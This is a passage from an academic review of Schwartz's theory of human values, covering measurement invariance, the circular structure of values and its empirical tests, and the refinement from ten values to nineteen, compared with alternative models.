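### Comparing countries

Suppose people in two countries care equally about conformity, but a translator in one of them chose a milder word for "obey". The milder word makes the portrait easier to identify with, so people there rate it half a point higher. A researcher who compared the averages would wrongly conclude that they are more conformist.

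Measurement invariance is the condition that rules this out. To test for it, researchers treat each rating as the sum of a starting level, the strength of the underlying value multiplied by a number called the loading, and some error. The loading shows how much the rating rises when the value is stronger. There are three main levels of invariance:

- **Configural:** the same items go with the same values in every country.
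- **Metric:** the loadings are also equal, so a given difference in a value has the same effect on ratings everywhere. Researchers can then compare relationships, such as whether security values predict opposition to immigration more strongly in Poland than in Germany.
- **Scalar:** the starting levels are equal as well, so people who hold a value equally strongly give the same rating on average. Researchers need this to compare averages, such as whether Poles value security more than Germans do.

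The mild translation of "obey" breaks scalar invariance because it raises the starting level of one item. Centring can remove a national habit of giving high ratings to everything, but it cannot correct a difference that affects only one or two items, such as this one.

Researchers have had difficulty establishing scalar invariance for the 21-item PVQ. Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues (2014), in *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test*, review studies of European Social Survey data that had to merge some neighbouring values and could distinguish only seven. These seven reached metric but not scalar invariance, so ranking countries by their average scores may be misleading. In a comparison of Poland and Germany using the 40-item version, every value except stimulation reached scalar invariance. Cieciuch and colleagues attribute this better result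 to the questionnaire's length. Some researchers accept a value as partially invariant if at least two of its items work the same way in every country compared, so a value measured with only two items qualifies only if both do.

In an early form of the 57-item questionnaire, 10 of the 19 values reached scalar invariance across eight countries. Cieciuch and colleagues then reanalysed the same answers with a more lenient, approximate test, and all 19 values passed. The usual, exact test requires loadings and starting levels to be identical in every country, whereas the approximate test lets them differ slightly, provided that the differences average zero and are mostly small. With a variance of 0.01, for example, about 95% of the differences would lie within 0.2 of zero.

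The approximate test applied a more lenient standard to the same data. Some leniency is reasonable, since no two translations are identical and simulations suggest that differences this small do not distort conclusions. But more values will pass a more lenient test, and Cieciuch and colleagues say that researchers still need to establish how much variation is safe. Their samples were also small and unrepresentative, with an average age of about 20 in New Zealand and 42 in Finland. Schwartz and Cieciuch later studied the PVQ-RR in 49 cultural groups.

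Researchers still disagree about the 21-item version. Sheppard, Bizumic and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, reviewed 233 publications and concluded that it has partial scalar invariance, a more favourable finding than Cieciuch and colleagues reported. They still warn against drawing conclusions from differences between cultures' average levels, because hardly any personality measure achieves full scalar invariance. Nobody yet knows how the new 20-item scale will perform.

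### Do people report the values they have?

All these questionnaires rely on people to describe themselves accurately. Someone who wants to be the sort of person who values honesty, but hardly cares about it, may still rate it highly, either to impress the researcher or because he believes the rating is true.

Schwartz considers whether people call values important without meaning it. He cites research he carried out with colleagues in Finland and Israel, which found that people's tendency to present themselves as having socially admired qualities was unrelated to their tendency to call values important. The research article's subtitle, "Much substance, some style", is slightly more cautious. As he describes it, the result also applies more clearly to people who exaggerate the importance of all values than to people who exaggerate only some.

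Centring does not correct selective exaggeration. Suppose respondent B wants to seem kinder and less domineering than he is, so he raises his benevolence rating from 4.5 to 5.5 and lowers his power rating from 2.5 to 1.5. Each value has two items on the 21-item PVQ, so the changes cancel out and his overall mean stays at 3.7. His centred benevolence score therefore rises from +0.8 to +1.8 and his centred power score falls from −1.2 to −2.2, the same one-point changes he made to his ratings.

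Forced choice could reduce this problem if the options were equally flattering, but values are hard to match this way. Most people would probably think it more admirable to care about helping others than about being in charge, and the gap may differ between countries. Correcting statistically for social desirability has a drawback too. People who value conformity want others to approve of them, so the correction might remove part of the value being measured.

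## The circle of conflict and compatibility

Schwartz's theory arranges its ten values in a circle according to how they relate to one another. Neighbouring values share a motivation, so people tend to give them similar priority, while values on opposite sides conflict. Several earlier researchers had also sorted values into types, but they treated the types as independent, so they could infer nothing about how much a person cared about custom from how much she cared about success.

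### Why values help or hinder each other

The circle depends on the assumption that acting on a value has psychological, practical and social consequences that can help or hinder the pursuit of other values. Suppose a student's friends invite him to go climbing on the weekend of a religious festival. If he goes, he gets the excitement he wants (stimulation), but he misses the festival (tradition), upsets his parents (conformity) and may feel guilty. If he stays, he serves both tradition and conformity, because his family expects him to keep the custom.

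Schwartz argues that some of these conflicts are general. People who accept customs handed down to them are less likely to look for novelty. Benevolence and conformity usually go together, because both lead people to behave in ways their close group approves of. These are only tendencies, and a surgeon's ambition to be the best in her hospital, for example, may save more patients than kindness alone would. For the theory to hold, opposite values must conflict often enough in ordinary life that most people end up putting one above the other.

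### Going round the circle

Starting from power, the order is power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, then conformity and tradition together, then security, which lies next to power again. Schwartz names a motivation that each pair of neighbours shares:

| Neighbours | Shared motivation |
|---|---|
| Power and achievement | Standing above others and having their esteem |
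| Achievement and hedonism | Satisfaction for oneself |
| Hedonism and stimulation | Pleasant excitement |
| Stimulation and self-direction | Interest in novelty and mastery for their own sake |
| Self-direction and universalism | Trust in one's own judgment and ease with diversity |
| Universalism and benevolence | Concern for others above selfish interests |
| Benevolence and conformity | Proper behaviour that keeps relationships close |
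| Benevolence and tradition | Devotion to one's own group |
| Conformity and tradition | Putting society's expectations before oneself |
| Tradition and security | Keeping existing arrangements that make life certain |
| Conformity and security | Order and harmony in relationships |
| Security and power | Controlling people and resources to reduce uncertainty |

Each pair of neighboring values on the circle shares a different motivation. Power and achievement share a wish for esteem, and achievement and hedonism share a concern with one's own satisfaction. Universalism, four steps past achievement, no longer involves the wish to stand above others. The remaining steps lead to security, which is next to power because people who fear uncertainty have a reason to seek control.

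The table helps explain the order but can't prove it, because some values that are not neighbours also share motivations. Self-direction and achievement both involve valuing skill, and a father who protects his children acts on both benevolence and security ("family security" is one of the items for security). Someone who knew only the definitions could probably justify a slightly different order.

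An earlier version of the theory did not place tradition outside conformity, but Schwartz revised the theory after tradition appeared there on maps of people's ratings. The two values now lie in the same direction from the centre because both put society's expectations before the self, so the circle's ten values lie in only nine directions. Tradition lies further out than conformity, and so further from the values on the other side of the circle, such as stimulation and hedonism.

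### Two dimensions and four higher-order values

Schwartz groups neighbouring values into four higher-order values, which form two opposing pairs. Openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) favours independent thought and new experience. It opposes conservation (security, conformity and tradition), which favours order, self-restriction and resistance to change. Self-enhancement (power and achievement) favours a person's own interests. It opposes self-transcendence (universalism and benevolence), which favours the interests of others. The woman with the job offer faces a conflict between self-enhancement and self-transcendence.

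The two dimensions are at right angles, so a person's position on one does not determine their position on the other. Two people who leave safe careers, one to start a company and get rich and the other to work in a refugee camp, may be equally open to change, but they probably differ on the other dimension.

Hedonism lies between stimulation and achievement. Like openness to change, it involves a liking for excitement, and like self-enhancement, it involves a focus on the self, so Schwartz relates it to both. Researchers who calculate scores for the four higher-order values have to decide whether to count hedonism under one, both or neither.

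Other researchers had already found similar oppositions by different methods. In studies of what parents want for their children, Melvin Kohn and Carmi Schooler found a dimension from self-direction to conformity. The psychologist Hans Eysenck described political attitudes with one dimension from liberal to conservative and another from tough-minded to tender-minded. Schwartz matches these with openness versus conservation and self-enhancement versus self-transcendence. The matches suggest that the two dimensions do not come only from his choice of items, though he made the comparisons himself.

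### What the circle predicts

The circle also predicts how values relate to anything else researchers measure, such as voting or religious attendance. Suppose support for a left-wing party correlates most positively with universalism and most negatively with security. Schwartz expects the correlations to fall steadily from universalism to security in both directions around the circle. A researcher therefore only has to predict which two values will have the highest and lowest correlations, and the circle gives the expected order of the others.

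One curve with this shape is *r* = 0.30 cos(angle), where the angle is the distance round the circle from the value with the highest correlation. The correlation is 0.30 at 0 degrees, 0 at 90 degrees and −0.30 at 180 degrees. A cosine is more specific than the theory requires, because it fixes how quickly the correlations fall, puts the lowest one exactly opposite the highest and makes the two equal in size. The theory requires only that the correlations fall in the right order, and the values need not be evenly spaced.

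A study of 151 Jewish schoolteachers in Israel shows the difference. Lilach Sagiv and Schwartz asked how ready they were for social contact with Israeli Arabs. They expected universalism to have the highest correlation, because it includes tolerance of people who live differently, and tradition to have the lowest, because contact exposes people to customs that compete with their own. They also expected power and achievement to matter little, because Jewish Israelis rarely competed with Arabs for jobs or status. The table compares their results with a cosine curve that peaks at universalism, assuming nine evenly spaced directions:

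| Value | Observed correlation | Cosine curve |
|---|---|---|
| Universalism | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Self-direction | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Stimulation | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Hedonism | 0.10 | −0.20 |
| Achievement | 0.12 | −0.38 |
| Power | 0.05 | −0.38 |
| Security | −0.31 | −0.20 |
| Tradition | −0.41 | 0.07 |
| Conformity | −0.19 | 0.07 |
| Benevolence | 0.13 | 0.31 |

The observed correlations fall in both directions around the circle from universalism to tradition, except for a slight rise at achievement. The cosine curve fits badly because its lowest point is opposite universalism, while the lowest correlation is at tradition, which is much closer to universalism. A cosine that peaked between self-direction and stimulation would fit better, but the argument about tolerance gives no reason to expect a peak there.

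Hanel, Zacharopoulos and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting sinusoidal patterns from circumplex models of psychological constructs*, developed an index of how closely correlations follow a sine wave. The fit was adequate to very good for two-thirds of the variables in the European Social Survey. This is a good result given that the theory does not require such a curve. If it did, the remaining third would count against it.

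Schwartz treats departures from the expected order as useful because they lead researchers to look for special conditions that strengthen or weaken a value's effect. This is sensible when departures are rare and researchers test the proposed condition on new data. If they could explain every departure after the fact, the prediction could never fail.

### How to map values

Schwartz tested the circle with multidimensional scaling, which turns a table of correlations into a map. Someone who knew only the distance between every pair of cities in a country could draw a map of them. Multidimensional scaling does the same with value items, treating a high correlation as a short distance. People who rate "daring" highly also tend to rate "an exciting life" highly, so those items appear close together, while "detachment" appears far from both.

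The 56 items of the SVS form 1,540 pairs, and no flat map can show all their correlations exactly. The program therefore searches for the arrangement with the least distortion. In the version Schwartz used, only the order of the correlations matters. The pair with the highest correlation should be closest together, the pair with the next highest should be next closest, and so on.

Two items on opposite sides of the map therefore have one of the lowest correlations in the sample, but that correlation need not be negative. The map would have opposite sides even if every pair of items correlated positively.

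The map shows 56 points without boundaries. Schwartz drew a line round the items for each value, avoiding overlaps, and then divided the map into wedges that met at a common centre. The map supported the circle if the wedges appeared in the predicted order.

### What the maps showed

In 1992 Schwartz published a map that averaged the results of 36 samples from 20 countries. Each of the ten values had its own region, in exactly the order of the revised theory. He treated the map only as a prototype, because averaging removes differences between cultures along with random error.

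The separate maps for the 97 samples in his 1994 article varied more. Fewer than a third had a distinct region for each of the ten values, but nearly all showed the two dimensions. Openness to change opposed conservation in 96 samples, and self-enhancement opposed self-transcendence in 94.

Schwartz measured how closely each map followed the full order by counting the "moves", or swaps of two neighbouring values, needed to correct it. For example, if hedonism lay between stimulation and self-direction, one move would put it back. Moving tradition to its place outside conformity counted as half a move. The median was 1.7 moves, and ten samples matched the theory perfectly. In all but one sample, the order was closer to the theory than expected by chance.

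Nine wedges can be arranged around a circle in 20,160 orders, not counting rotations and mirror images, so a typical error of fewer than two moves is much better than chance. But beating chance is a low standard for a theory of universal structure, and only about one sample in ten had the exact order. Schwartz concludes that the order is a reasonable approximation in the vast majority of samples, though not universal in its exact form.

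The fit was weaker in the Far East and South America than in Europe and other Western countries, although every region had some close matches. Brazilian students matched the theory perfectly. One group of Chinese teachers needed 1.5 moves to match it, while another, in Hebei province, needed 6. This gap within one country suggests that some of the variation comes from the sample rather than national culture. None of the samples can show whether the circle exists outside literate societies.

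Schwartz also used the maps to look for missing values. When he left out all the items for one higher-order value, the map had an empty area where they would have been. The full maps had no large empty areas. Local researchers had added values in 19 samples, and nearly all of these landed in the region of an existing value. The one exception was a set of four items about good citizenship, which formed their own region among Polish teachers but not among Polish students.

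The maps did not separate Rokeach's terminal values from his instrumental ones. In a study that Schwartz cites, 166 Israeli teachers rated 16 values twice, once in terminal form and once in instrumental form. The two forms received almost the same ratings and appeared in almost the same places on the map. Schwartz therefore dropped the distinction and defined all values as goals.

### Stricter tests

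Drawing regions on a map leaves room for judgement. A line can often be bent slightly to take in an awkward item, and a researcher who expects a circle may bend it to produce one. Steinmetz, Isidor and Baeuerle (2012), in *Testing the Circular Structure of Human Values*, object that this method has no objective standard of success. They also cite work showing that multidimensional scaling is biased towards circular patterns.

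As precautions, Schwartz applied his 70% rule for regions and had at least two judges search every map for values and structures that the theory did not predict. The method could also reject a value. Schwartz left out spirituality, the possible eleventh value, because it had its own region in only 42% of samples, even under a looser rule. These precautions make it unlikely that judgement created the two dimensions, which appeared in nearly every sample. They give less support to the exact order of neighbouring values, which a small change to a line can alter.

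Confirmatory factor analysis leaves less room for judgement, but tests of the circle using it have had mixed results. According to Steinmetz and colleagues, Schwartz and Klaus Boehnke tested several versions of the circle in 2004 on pooled data from 46 samples, and the pooling could have hidden differences between cultures. In 2007 Alain Perrinjaquet and colleagues tested the circle in one Swiss and one French sample and did not find it, but those two samples may have been unusual.

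Steinmetz and colleagues tried to avoid both problems. They collected 318 tables of correlations between the ten values, from 88 studies and the European Social Survey, covering 251,239 people in 65 countries. The tables differed too much to combine, so they sorted them into eight groups with similar correlations and fitted a mathematical model of a circle to each group. In this model, the correlation between two values falls as the angle between them grows, up to 180 degrees. Neighbouring values need not be equally spaced. A program estimates the angle of each value and calculates how badly the model's correlations fit the data, so researchers don't have to draw any lines themselves.

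In the table of results, each label names only the most common kinds of study in its group, and the last column gives the estimated correlation between opposite points on the circle.

| Group | People | Misfit (acceptable below 0.06) | Match with the theory's order | Correlation of opposites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latin European and Latin American students | 18,615 | 0.046 | Very good | −0.11 |
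| German-speaking and Nordic countries, European Social Survey | 86,337 | 0.057 | Good | −0.20 |
| Latin European and English-speaking countries | 17,077 | 0.000 | Good | 0.04 |
| Europe, other surveys | 19,399 | 0.094 | Good | −0.03 |
| Nordic students | 11,152 | Not available | Good | −1.00 |
| Eastern Europe, European Social Survey | 74,136 | 0.080 | Very bad | 0.11 |
| No dominant region | 20,220 | 0.092 | Very bad | 0.32 |
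| English-speaking and Latin American countries, mostly SVS | 4,743 | 0.038 | Bad | 0.62 |

The circle passed both tests in three groups, which together contain just under half of the people. Its misfit was acceptable and the values were in roughly the right order. It clearly failed in two groups, which contain more than a third of the people. There, openness to change and self-enhancement clustered on one side, and conservation and self-transcendence on the other. People who rated power highly also tended to rate self-direction highly, and those who rated tradition highly also tended to rate universalism highly. Steinmetz and colleagues suggest that these people's values may vary mainly between modern and traditional.

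A good statistical fit is not enough on its own. In the group from English-speaking and Latin American countries, the misfit was low, but all ten values lay on one half of the circle, so none of them were really opposites.

Some of the failures may come from measurement. The correlations contained measurement error, which can obscure a circular order, and Steinmetz and colleagues had to assume that the questionnaires worked the same way everywhere. But the survey method alone cannot explain the poor fit in Eastern Europe, because the German-speaking and Nordic group came mostly from the same survey, used the same questionnaire and fitted the circle. Region alone does not explain it either, because Eastern European studies made up about a quarter of the group from other European surveys, where the order was good. The best conclusion is that the circle describes many populations well but not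 all of them, and that nobody has fully explained the difference.

### Do opposite values really oppose each other?

If opposite values conflict, people who rate one highly should rate the other low. In uncorrected ratings, this pattern is weak or absent. In the European data that Borg and Bardi analysed, 98% of the correlations between the ten values were positive, and the lowest was −0.04. In the three groups that best fitted Steinmetz and colleagues' model, correlations between opposite values ranged from −0.20 to 0.04.

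Schwartz attributes this to people's tendency to give generally high or low ratings. Opposing values do correlate negatively after centring, which subtracts each person's average rating from their scores, but partly because the subtraction itself pushes correlations downward.

He used this explanation against Valerie Braithwaite, who had asked people how important various goals were for society. She found two separate factors, "international harmony and equality" and "national strength and order". These resemble universalism and security, which should conflict according to the theory, but the two factors correlated positively in all three of her samples, at 0.12, 0.23 and 0.38. She therefore treated them as largely independent.

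Schwartz replied that Braithwaite's own data showed a conflict. The two factors had opposite relationships with every attitude and behaviour she studied, including attitudes to income redistribution and crime control, willingness to protest, and voting. This is a strong reply, because a habit of giving high ratings would not produce these opposite relationships. But Braithwaite's result still matters, since someone can sincerely want both equality and a strong nation, even if the two goals favour different parties.

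People may also place values close together because the values have similar meanings. Coelho, Hanel and colleagues (2018) asked 1,086 people in Britain and Brazil to compare what different values mean, for example by sorting them into piles. The participants didn't have to say which values mattered to them, yet the resulting maps broadly matched the circle. This supports the claim that people recognise the same pattern of similarities. It also means the circle could appear in questionnaire data partly because people understand "obedient" and "politeness" as related ideas, even if there is no conflict in how they act.

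### Conflict within one person

The maps described so far mostly compare people with each other, but Schwartz's explanation is about conflicts that each person experiences. A pattern across people need not hold within any one of them. For example, fast typists may make fewer mistakes than slow ones because they have practised more, but any typist who speeds up will probably make more mistakes. Similarly, finding that some people in a sample care mainly about power and others mainly about universalism would not show that anyone in either group had ever felt a conflict between the two.

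In 2014, Tobias Gollan and Erich Witte were the first to test whether individual adults' value profiles fitted the circle. They found that the circular pattern holds within individuals as well as across them. Their method assumed the circle, so it could not show whether one would emerge without that assumption.

In a 2017 article, Ingwer Borg, Anat Bardi and Schwartz used unfolding, a method that does not assume a circle. Unfolding places people and values on the same map, with each person close to the values they rate highly and far from those they rate low. If power and universalism lie on opposite sides of the map, no position is close to both, so the map can fit well only if few people give both values top priority.

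They applied unfolding to five samples: 327 psychology students, 69 other students and 2,261 adults in Britain, 151 adults in the United States and 75 students in Iran. Across the samples, they used three different questionnaires. In all five, the values formed a clear circle, largely in the predicted order, and the map represented most individuals well.

The order of the values is better evidence for the theory than the circular shape, which can result from how the ratings are converted. Unfolding requires distances, so researchers subtract each rating from a fixed number. Borg and Bardi warn that if this number is too large, all the distances become similar. The program then places the values on a circle with the respondents near the middle, and the fit looks good whatever people answered. Borg and Bardi add that the right number is harder to choose for centred ratings, which the five-sample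 study used.

Borg and Bardi repeated the analysis with uncentred ratings, for which the highest point on the rating scale is the natural choice. The map then needed three dimensions. In the sample of 69 students, a flat map showed no circle. With a third dimension, which mostly reflected each person's average rating, the values in every sample lay almost on a flat plane and formed a circle there. The four higher-order values always followed the predicted pattern. Centring therefore probably did not create the earlier result.

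These tests used people's general priorities. *Between‐ and within‐person structures of value traits and value states* distinguishes these lasting preferences from value states, or what matters to someone at a particular time. The woman with the job offer may care about little except success while preparing for an interview and little except her father when he is ill. Over a year, she may act on both values and rarely have to choose between them. Unfolding shows that people seldom give top priority to two opposite values, but it doesn't show that pursuing one on a given day makes the other harder to pursue. Experiments that strengthen one value and measure whether its opposite weakens come closer to testing that.

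## How many values there are

Schwartz considered his division of values into ten arbitrary because he thought they formed a continuum. In 2012 he and his colleagues proposed dividing them into nineteen, hoping this would explain and predict more. They observed that every study using the theory had until then treated the ten values as separate, although the continuum was the theory's central assumption.

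### What could make a list wrong

Schwartz's theory arranges values on a continuum, which can be divided into ten values or nineteen, just as a range of colours can be divided more or less finely. Neither number is wrong, but a list of values can still be flawed. It can omit part of the range, group values that lie far apart, or separate two values that people don't distinguish.

A list of values can have the same faults, so researchers can test it even if there is no single correct number of values. Two lists without these faults may suit different purposes. Four higher-order values may be enough for a rough comparison of age groups, while a study of recycling needs to separate concern for nature from concern for equality.

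A missing value is much harder to find than a missing colour. A physicist can produce light of any visible wavelength and check whether the chart has a name for it, but nobody can produce every possible human goal. Researchers know the range of values only through the survey items they have thought to include.

### From ten values to nineteen

Schwartz and colleagues searched the definitions of the ten values for parts that might be values in their own right. They then checked whether the items for different parts lay apart on maps from 344 samples in 83 countries, and whether four earlier factor analyses had separated them. The definition of stimulation, for example, includes excitement, novelty and challenge, but its items lay close together, so they kept it as one value. The items for self-direction formed two groups, one about thinking for oneself, which lay nearer universalism, and one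 about acting for oneself, which lay nearer stimulation.

| Original value | Refined value | Central goal |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Self-direction–thought | Freedom to develop one's own ideas and abilities |
| Self-direction | Self-direction–action | Freedom to decide what one does |
| Stimulation | Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and change |
| Hedonism | Hedonism | Pleasure and gratification of the senses |
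| Achievement | Achievement | Success by social standards |
| Power | Power–dominance | Control over people |
| Power | Power–resources | Control over material and social resources |
| Power and security | Face | Keeping up one's public image and avoiding humiliation |
| Security | Security–personal | Safety in one's immediate surroundings |
| Security | Security–societal | Safety and stability in society at large |
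| Tradition | Tradition | Keeping up cultural, family or religious traditions |
| Conformity | Conformity–rules | Obeying rules, laws and formal obligations |
| Conformity | Conformity–interpersonal | Not upsetting or harming other people |
| Tradition (items only) | Humility | Recognising one's insignificance in the larger scheme of things |
| Benevolence | Benevolence–dependability | Being someone the group can rely on |
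| Benevolence | Benevolence–caring | Devotion to the welfare of the group's members |
| Universalism | Universalism–concern | Equality, justice and protection for everyone |
| Universalism | Universalism–nature | Preserving the natural environment |
| Universalism | Universalism–tolerance | Accepting and understanding people who are different |

Face and humility lie on the borders between older values. A minister who hides a mistake from the press may dread public shame without wanting higher office. The first questionnaire included such concerns under power, with items such as "preserving my public image". But on the maps, these items lay closer to security than the other power items did. Face has something of both values, because a good reputation gives people influence and protects them from attack.

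Humility became a separate value because Schwartz had measured tradition partly with the items "humble" and "accepting my portion in life", although the definition of tradition mentions only customs and ideas. A person can follow religious customs without being humble. People may put their own interests aside because society expects it or because they care about others, so Schwartz and colleagues place humility between conservation and self-transcendence.

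The nineteen values cover the same circle as the ten, so researchers can combine neighbouring values to recover the original list. The maps suggest counting face under security and humility under conformity, although the items for face originally belonged to power and those for humility to tradition.

### Do people distinguish all nineteen?

To test the new list, Schwartz and colleagues wrote three one-sentence portraits for each value and gave them to 6,059 people in 15 samples from 10 countries. Almost two-thirds of the participants were university students, and most of the countries were fairly rich. Confirmatory factor analysis supported nineteen separate values, but only after the researchers dropped nine of the 57 portraits and moved another to a different value. With all 57 portraits included, one measure of fit fell short of the usual standard.

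They then drew a map for each sample from the remaining 48 portraits. On average, 17.8 of the nineteen values had a region of their own, a much better result than for the ten values in 1994. Humility and interpersonal conformity were the least clearly distinguished, and they shared a region on one of the two maps that combined several samples. Universalism and benevolence changed places in all 15 samples, with benevolence next to self-direction. The researchers had no definitive explanation for this, but it affects the order of the values more than their number.

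The separate regions are weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers deliberately made the portraits for each value more alike than before. One portrait for power–resources says that being wealthy is important to the person, and another mentions the feeling of power that money can bring. Anyone who agrees with one will probably agree with the other, so the two are bound to lie close together. Similar portraits about a love of gardening would probably form a separate region too. The regions show that people can tell the nineteen values apart, but not that these are the best nineteen to distinguish.

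A more important test is therefore whether the finer values relate differently to other things. Schwartz and colleagues cite a study of views on immigration in Italy, Spain and Germany by Michele Vecchione and others. In all three countries, societal security strongly predicted the view that immigration has bad consequences, while personal security did not predict it. A single security score would have hidden that people who held this view were worried about social order and not about their own safety.

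Combining values can also hide opposite relationships. In an Italian sample, older people cared more about nature (a correlation of 0.26 with age) and about equality and justice (0.17), but less about tolerance (−0.13). In an earlier sample from the same population, the broad value of universalism, which combines these three, had a correlation of only 0.09 with age, which suggests that age hardly matters.

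The gains in overall prediction were smaller. The ten values explained 14.3% of the variation in how far people agreed that it is hard to get ahead without lots of money, and the nineteen explained 16.5%. For the view that gay couples should have the same rights as married couples, the figure rose from 13.0% to 15.3%. Both outcomes were opinions, and at the time there was no evidence that the nineteen values predicted behaviour any better than the ten.

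### Later tests

The 2012 study used the same people to choose its portraits and to test them, so the list of nineteen values needed testing on new people. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2022) did this in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, using answers from 53,472 people to 32 language versions of the revised questionnaire, the PVQ-RR. The questionnaire measured 15 of the values reliably in the vast majority of groups and two more in most groups. Their statistical models could distinguish almost all the values in every group, and the values lay around the circle in the predicted order. These results support the list much more strongly than the original study did, though they still depend on a single questionnaire.

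In *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave the PVQ-RR to 9,590 people aged 11 to 60, with an average age of about 21. The four higher-order values lay opposite each other as the theory predicts, but humility had a reliability of only 0.47, the lowest of the nineteen values. They report that humility is also the least reliable value in other cultures, and that Schwartz and Cieciuch attribute this to its position between two higher-order values, which is hard to capture with three items.

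Dependability was a bigger problem. In theory, dependability and caring are the two halves of benevolence, but on the Chinese map dependability lay opposite caring, between self-enhancement and conservation. Wang and colleagues suggest that Chinese people see being trustworthy partly as a condition of success and partly as fulfilling the duties of one's role. They proposed this explanation after seeing the result, but the result itself is unlikely to be due to chance, because the Chinese sample in the 49-group study had shown the same pattern. A single benevolence score would therefore combine two values that lie far apart for these respondents. The finer list avoids this error by separating them, but dependability may not mean the same thing everywhere.

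The two security values were also out of place, close to universalism. Wang and colleagues think people in a collectivist culture see their own safety as part of everyone's welfare.

*Testing and Extending Schwartz Refined Value Theory Using a Best–Worst Scaling Approach* tested the nineteen values with a different kind of questionnaire, a forced-choice scale. Three studies, with 784, 439 and 383 people, supported the refined theory, so the nineteen values are not merely a product of the PVQ-RR. The studies also supported a twentieth value, animal welfare, which can conflict with universalism–nature. To save the seabirds on an island, for example, conservationists may have to poison the rats that eat their eggs. Someone who values the natural environment has a reason to support this, but someone who values animal welfare has a reason to object. If nature can be divided in this way, other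 values probably can be too, so the list could grow again, as it did from ten values to nineteen.

### Is anything missing?

Dividing a value more finely does not show whether the whole list has gaps. Schwartz wrote in 1994 that nobody could settle definitively whether it does. In his two checks, hardly any locally added values fell outside the existing regions, and the maps had no large empty areas.

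Neither check is conclusive. A flat map has to put every item somewhere, so an item can fall within a value's region without sharing its goal. For example, "a world of beauty" counts as an item for protecting nature, but someone may love paintings and music and care little about forests. The search for empty areas also missed a gap between power and security, perhaps because it was too small to count as a large empty area in 1994. Schwartz and colleagues later reported that earlier maps had often shown this gap, which the value of face now fills.

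Health may be another omission. Schwartz had treated it as part of security, but in 45% of the 255 samples that used the first questionnaire, the item for health fell outside security. Schwartz and colleagues concluded that health may be a separate value whose meaning varies considerably between cultures, but they did not add it to the nineteen.

Schwartz had left out spirituality for a similar reason, because it had its own region in fewer than half the samples. Conformity often lacked its own region too, but it usually shared one with a neighbour in those samples, so its place on the circle was still clear. Schwartz was looking for values that people recognise everywhere, and by that standard he was right to reject spirituality. But spirituality may still be important, and distinct from the other values, in places where people do recognise it, so a study of monks that measured only the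 values on Schwartz's list could miss what matters most to them.

de Wet, Wetzelhütter and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the Relative Comprehensiveness of Schwartz’s Ten Value Types*, looked for gaps by comparing Schwartz's list with Rokeach's. They gave the 21-item PVQ and Rokeach's questionnaire to 453 students in Austria, Nigeria and South Africa. They first sorted the items of each questionnaire into groups with similar ratings, and then sorted those groups into five broader ones. If Schwartz's values covered everything in Rokeach's, each of the five should have included some of Schwartz's items. One did not. It contained six of Rokeach's values that Schwartz's questionnaire did not accommodate: self-respect, wisdom, and being broadminded, independent, imaginative and courageous.

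This result probably reflects the questionnaires more than the theory. The 21-item PVQ has a portrait of a person who likes to be creative and do things in her own way, which is close to being imaginative and independent. The six values may have stayed separate partly because they all came from the same questionnaire, with its own style of wording. Hanel, Litzellachner and Maio (2018), in *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models*, saw signs of such an effect when they mapped the PVQ-RR together with another value questionnaire. When they added a third dimension to the map, it seemed mainly to separate the two questionnaires.

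de Wet and colleagues expect that Schwartz's longer questionnaires would accommodate all six values, because they include items close to each of them. They have not tested this, and some of the matches are loose. For self-respect, the closest portraits in the PVQ-RR describe people who want to make their own decisions and do everything independently. A man can be fiercely independent and still think badly of himself. The researchers also left out Rokeach's "salvation", because students who were not Protestant Christians might have found it hard to relate to, so their test could not show whether Schwartz's list has a gap in religious values.

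### Fifteen values from the same questionnaire

In 2009 Knoppen and Saris proposed a list of fifteen values, based on answers to the 40-item PVQ from two samples of students at the University of Gießen in Germany (395 and 321 people). They tested whether the items for each of Schwartz's values belonged together, and split the value if they did not. For example, the items for humility and for keeping traditions correlated at only about 0.3 after correction for measurement error. They also recommended dropping seven items that fitted badly, including the portrait of a person who wants to be rich, which students treated as a sign of achievement rather than power.

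| Schwartz's ten values | Knoppen and Saris's fifteen |
|---|---|
| Tradition | Tradition; humility |
| Conformity | Self-restraint; norm-following |
| Security | Societal security |
| Power | Power |
| Achievement | Achieving goals; achieving recognition |
| Hedonism | Hedonism |
| Stimulation | Stimulation |
| Self-direction | Autonomy of thought; autonomy of action |
| Universalism | Social equality; preservation of nature |
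| Benevolence | Benevolence |

Most of these divisions reappear among the nineteen values, but Schwartz and colleagues used Knoppen and Saris's analysis as evidence when they drew up their list, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. The two lists disagree most clearly over achievement. Knoppen and Saris's analysis found two groups of achievement items, but these correlated at about 0.8, and Schwartz and colleagues judged them too similar and too unclear in meaning to count as two values. Face is missing from the fifteen because the 40-item PVQ has no items about it.

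The fifteen values also had a practical advantage in predicting behaviour. Knoppen and Saris compared how well broad universalism and the narrower value of preserving nature predicted ten kinds of environmentally friendly behaviour. Preserving nature had the higher correlation with all ten.

### Gouveia's six

The Brazilian psychologist Valdiney Gouveia needs only six basic values. His functional theory holds that values have two functions: they express needs, either for survival or for thriving, and they guide actions towards goals that are personal, social or "central", which lies between the two. Combining the two kinds of need with the three kinds of goal gives six values, each with three items:

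| | Personal goals | Central goals | Social goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thriving needs | Excitement: emotion, pleasure, sexuality | Suprapersonal: beauty, knowledge, maturity | Interactive: affection, belonging, support |
| Survival needs | Promotion: power, prestige, success | Existence: health, stability, survival | Normative: obedience, religiosity, tradition |

Gouveia's functions fix the number of values, which Schwartz's three requirements cannot do. But that number is only as well supported as the functions themselves. Someone who recognised three kinds of need would get nine values from the same reasoning.

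In 2014 Schwartz replied that this theory was not distinct from his own. Data from Hanel and colleagues largely support him. Among 271 psychology students at Cardiff University, normative values correlated with tradition (0.71), promotion with achievement and the two power values (0.54 to 0.59), and excitement with hedonism (0.56).

Suprapersonal values are the exception. Their highest correlation with any of Schwartz's nineteen values was 0.37, with achievement, and their correlations with concern for equality and with self-direction were almost as high. Schwartz has no separate value for beauty or knowledge, although Allport and Vernon had treated aesthetic and theoretical interests as two of their six values. Gouveia's list has larger gaps, since none of its 18 items mentions freedom or justice.

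### Which list predicts behaviour best?

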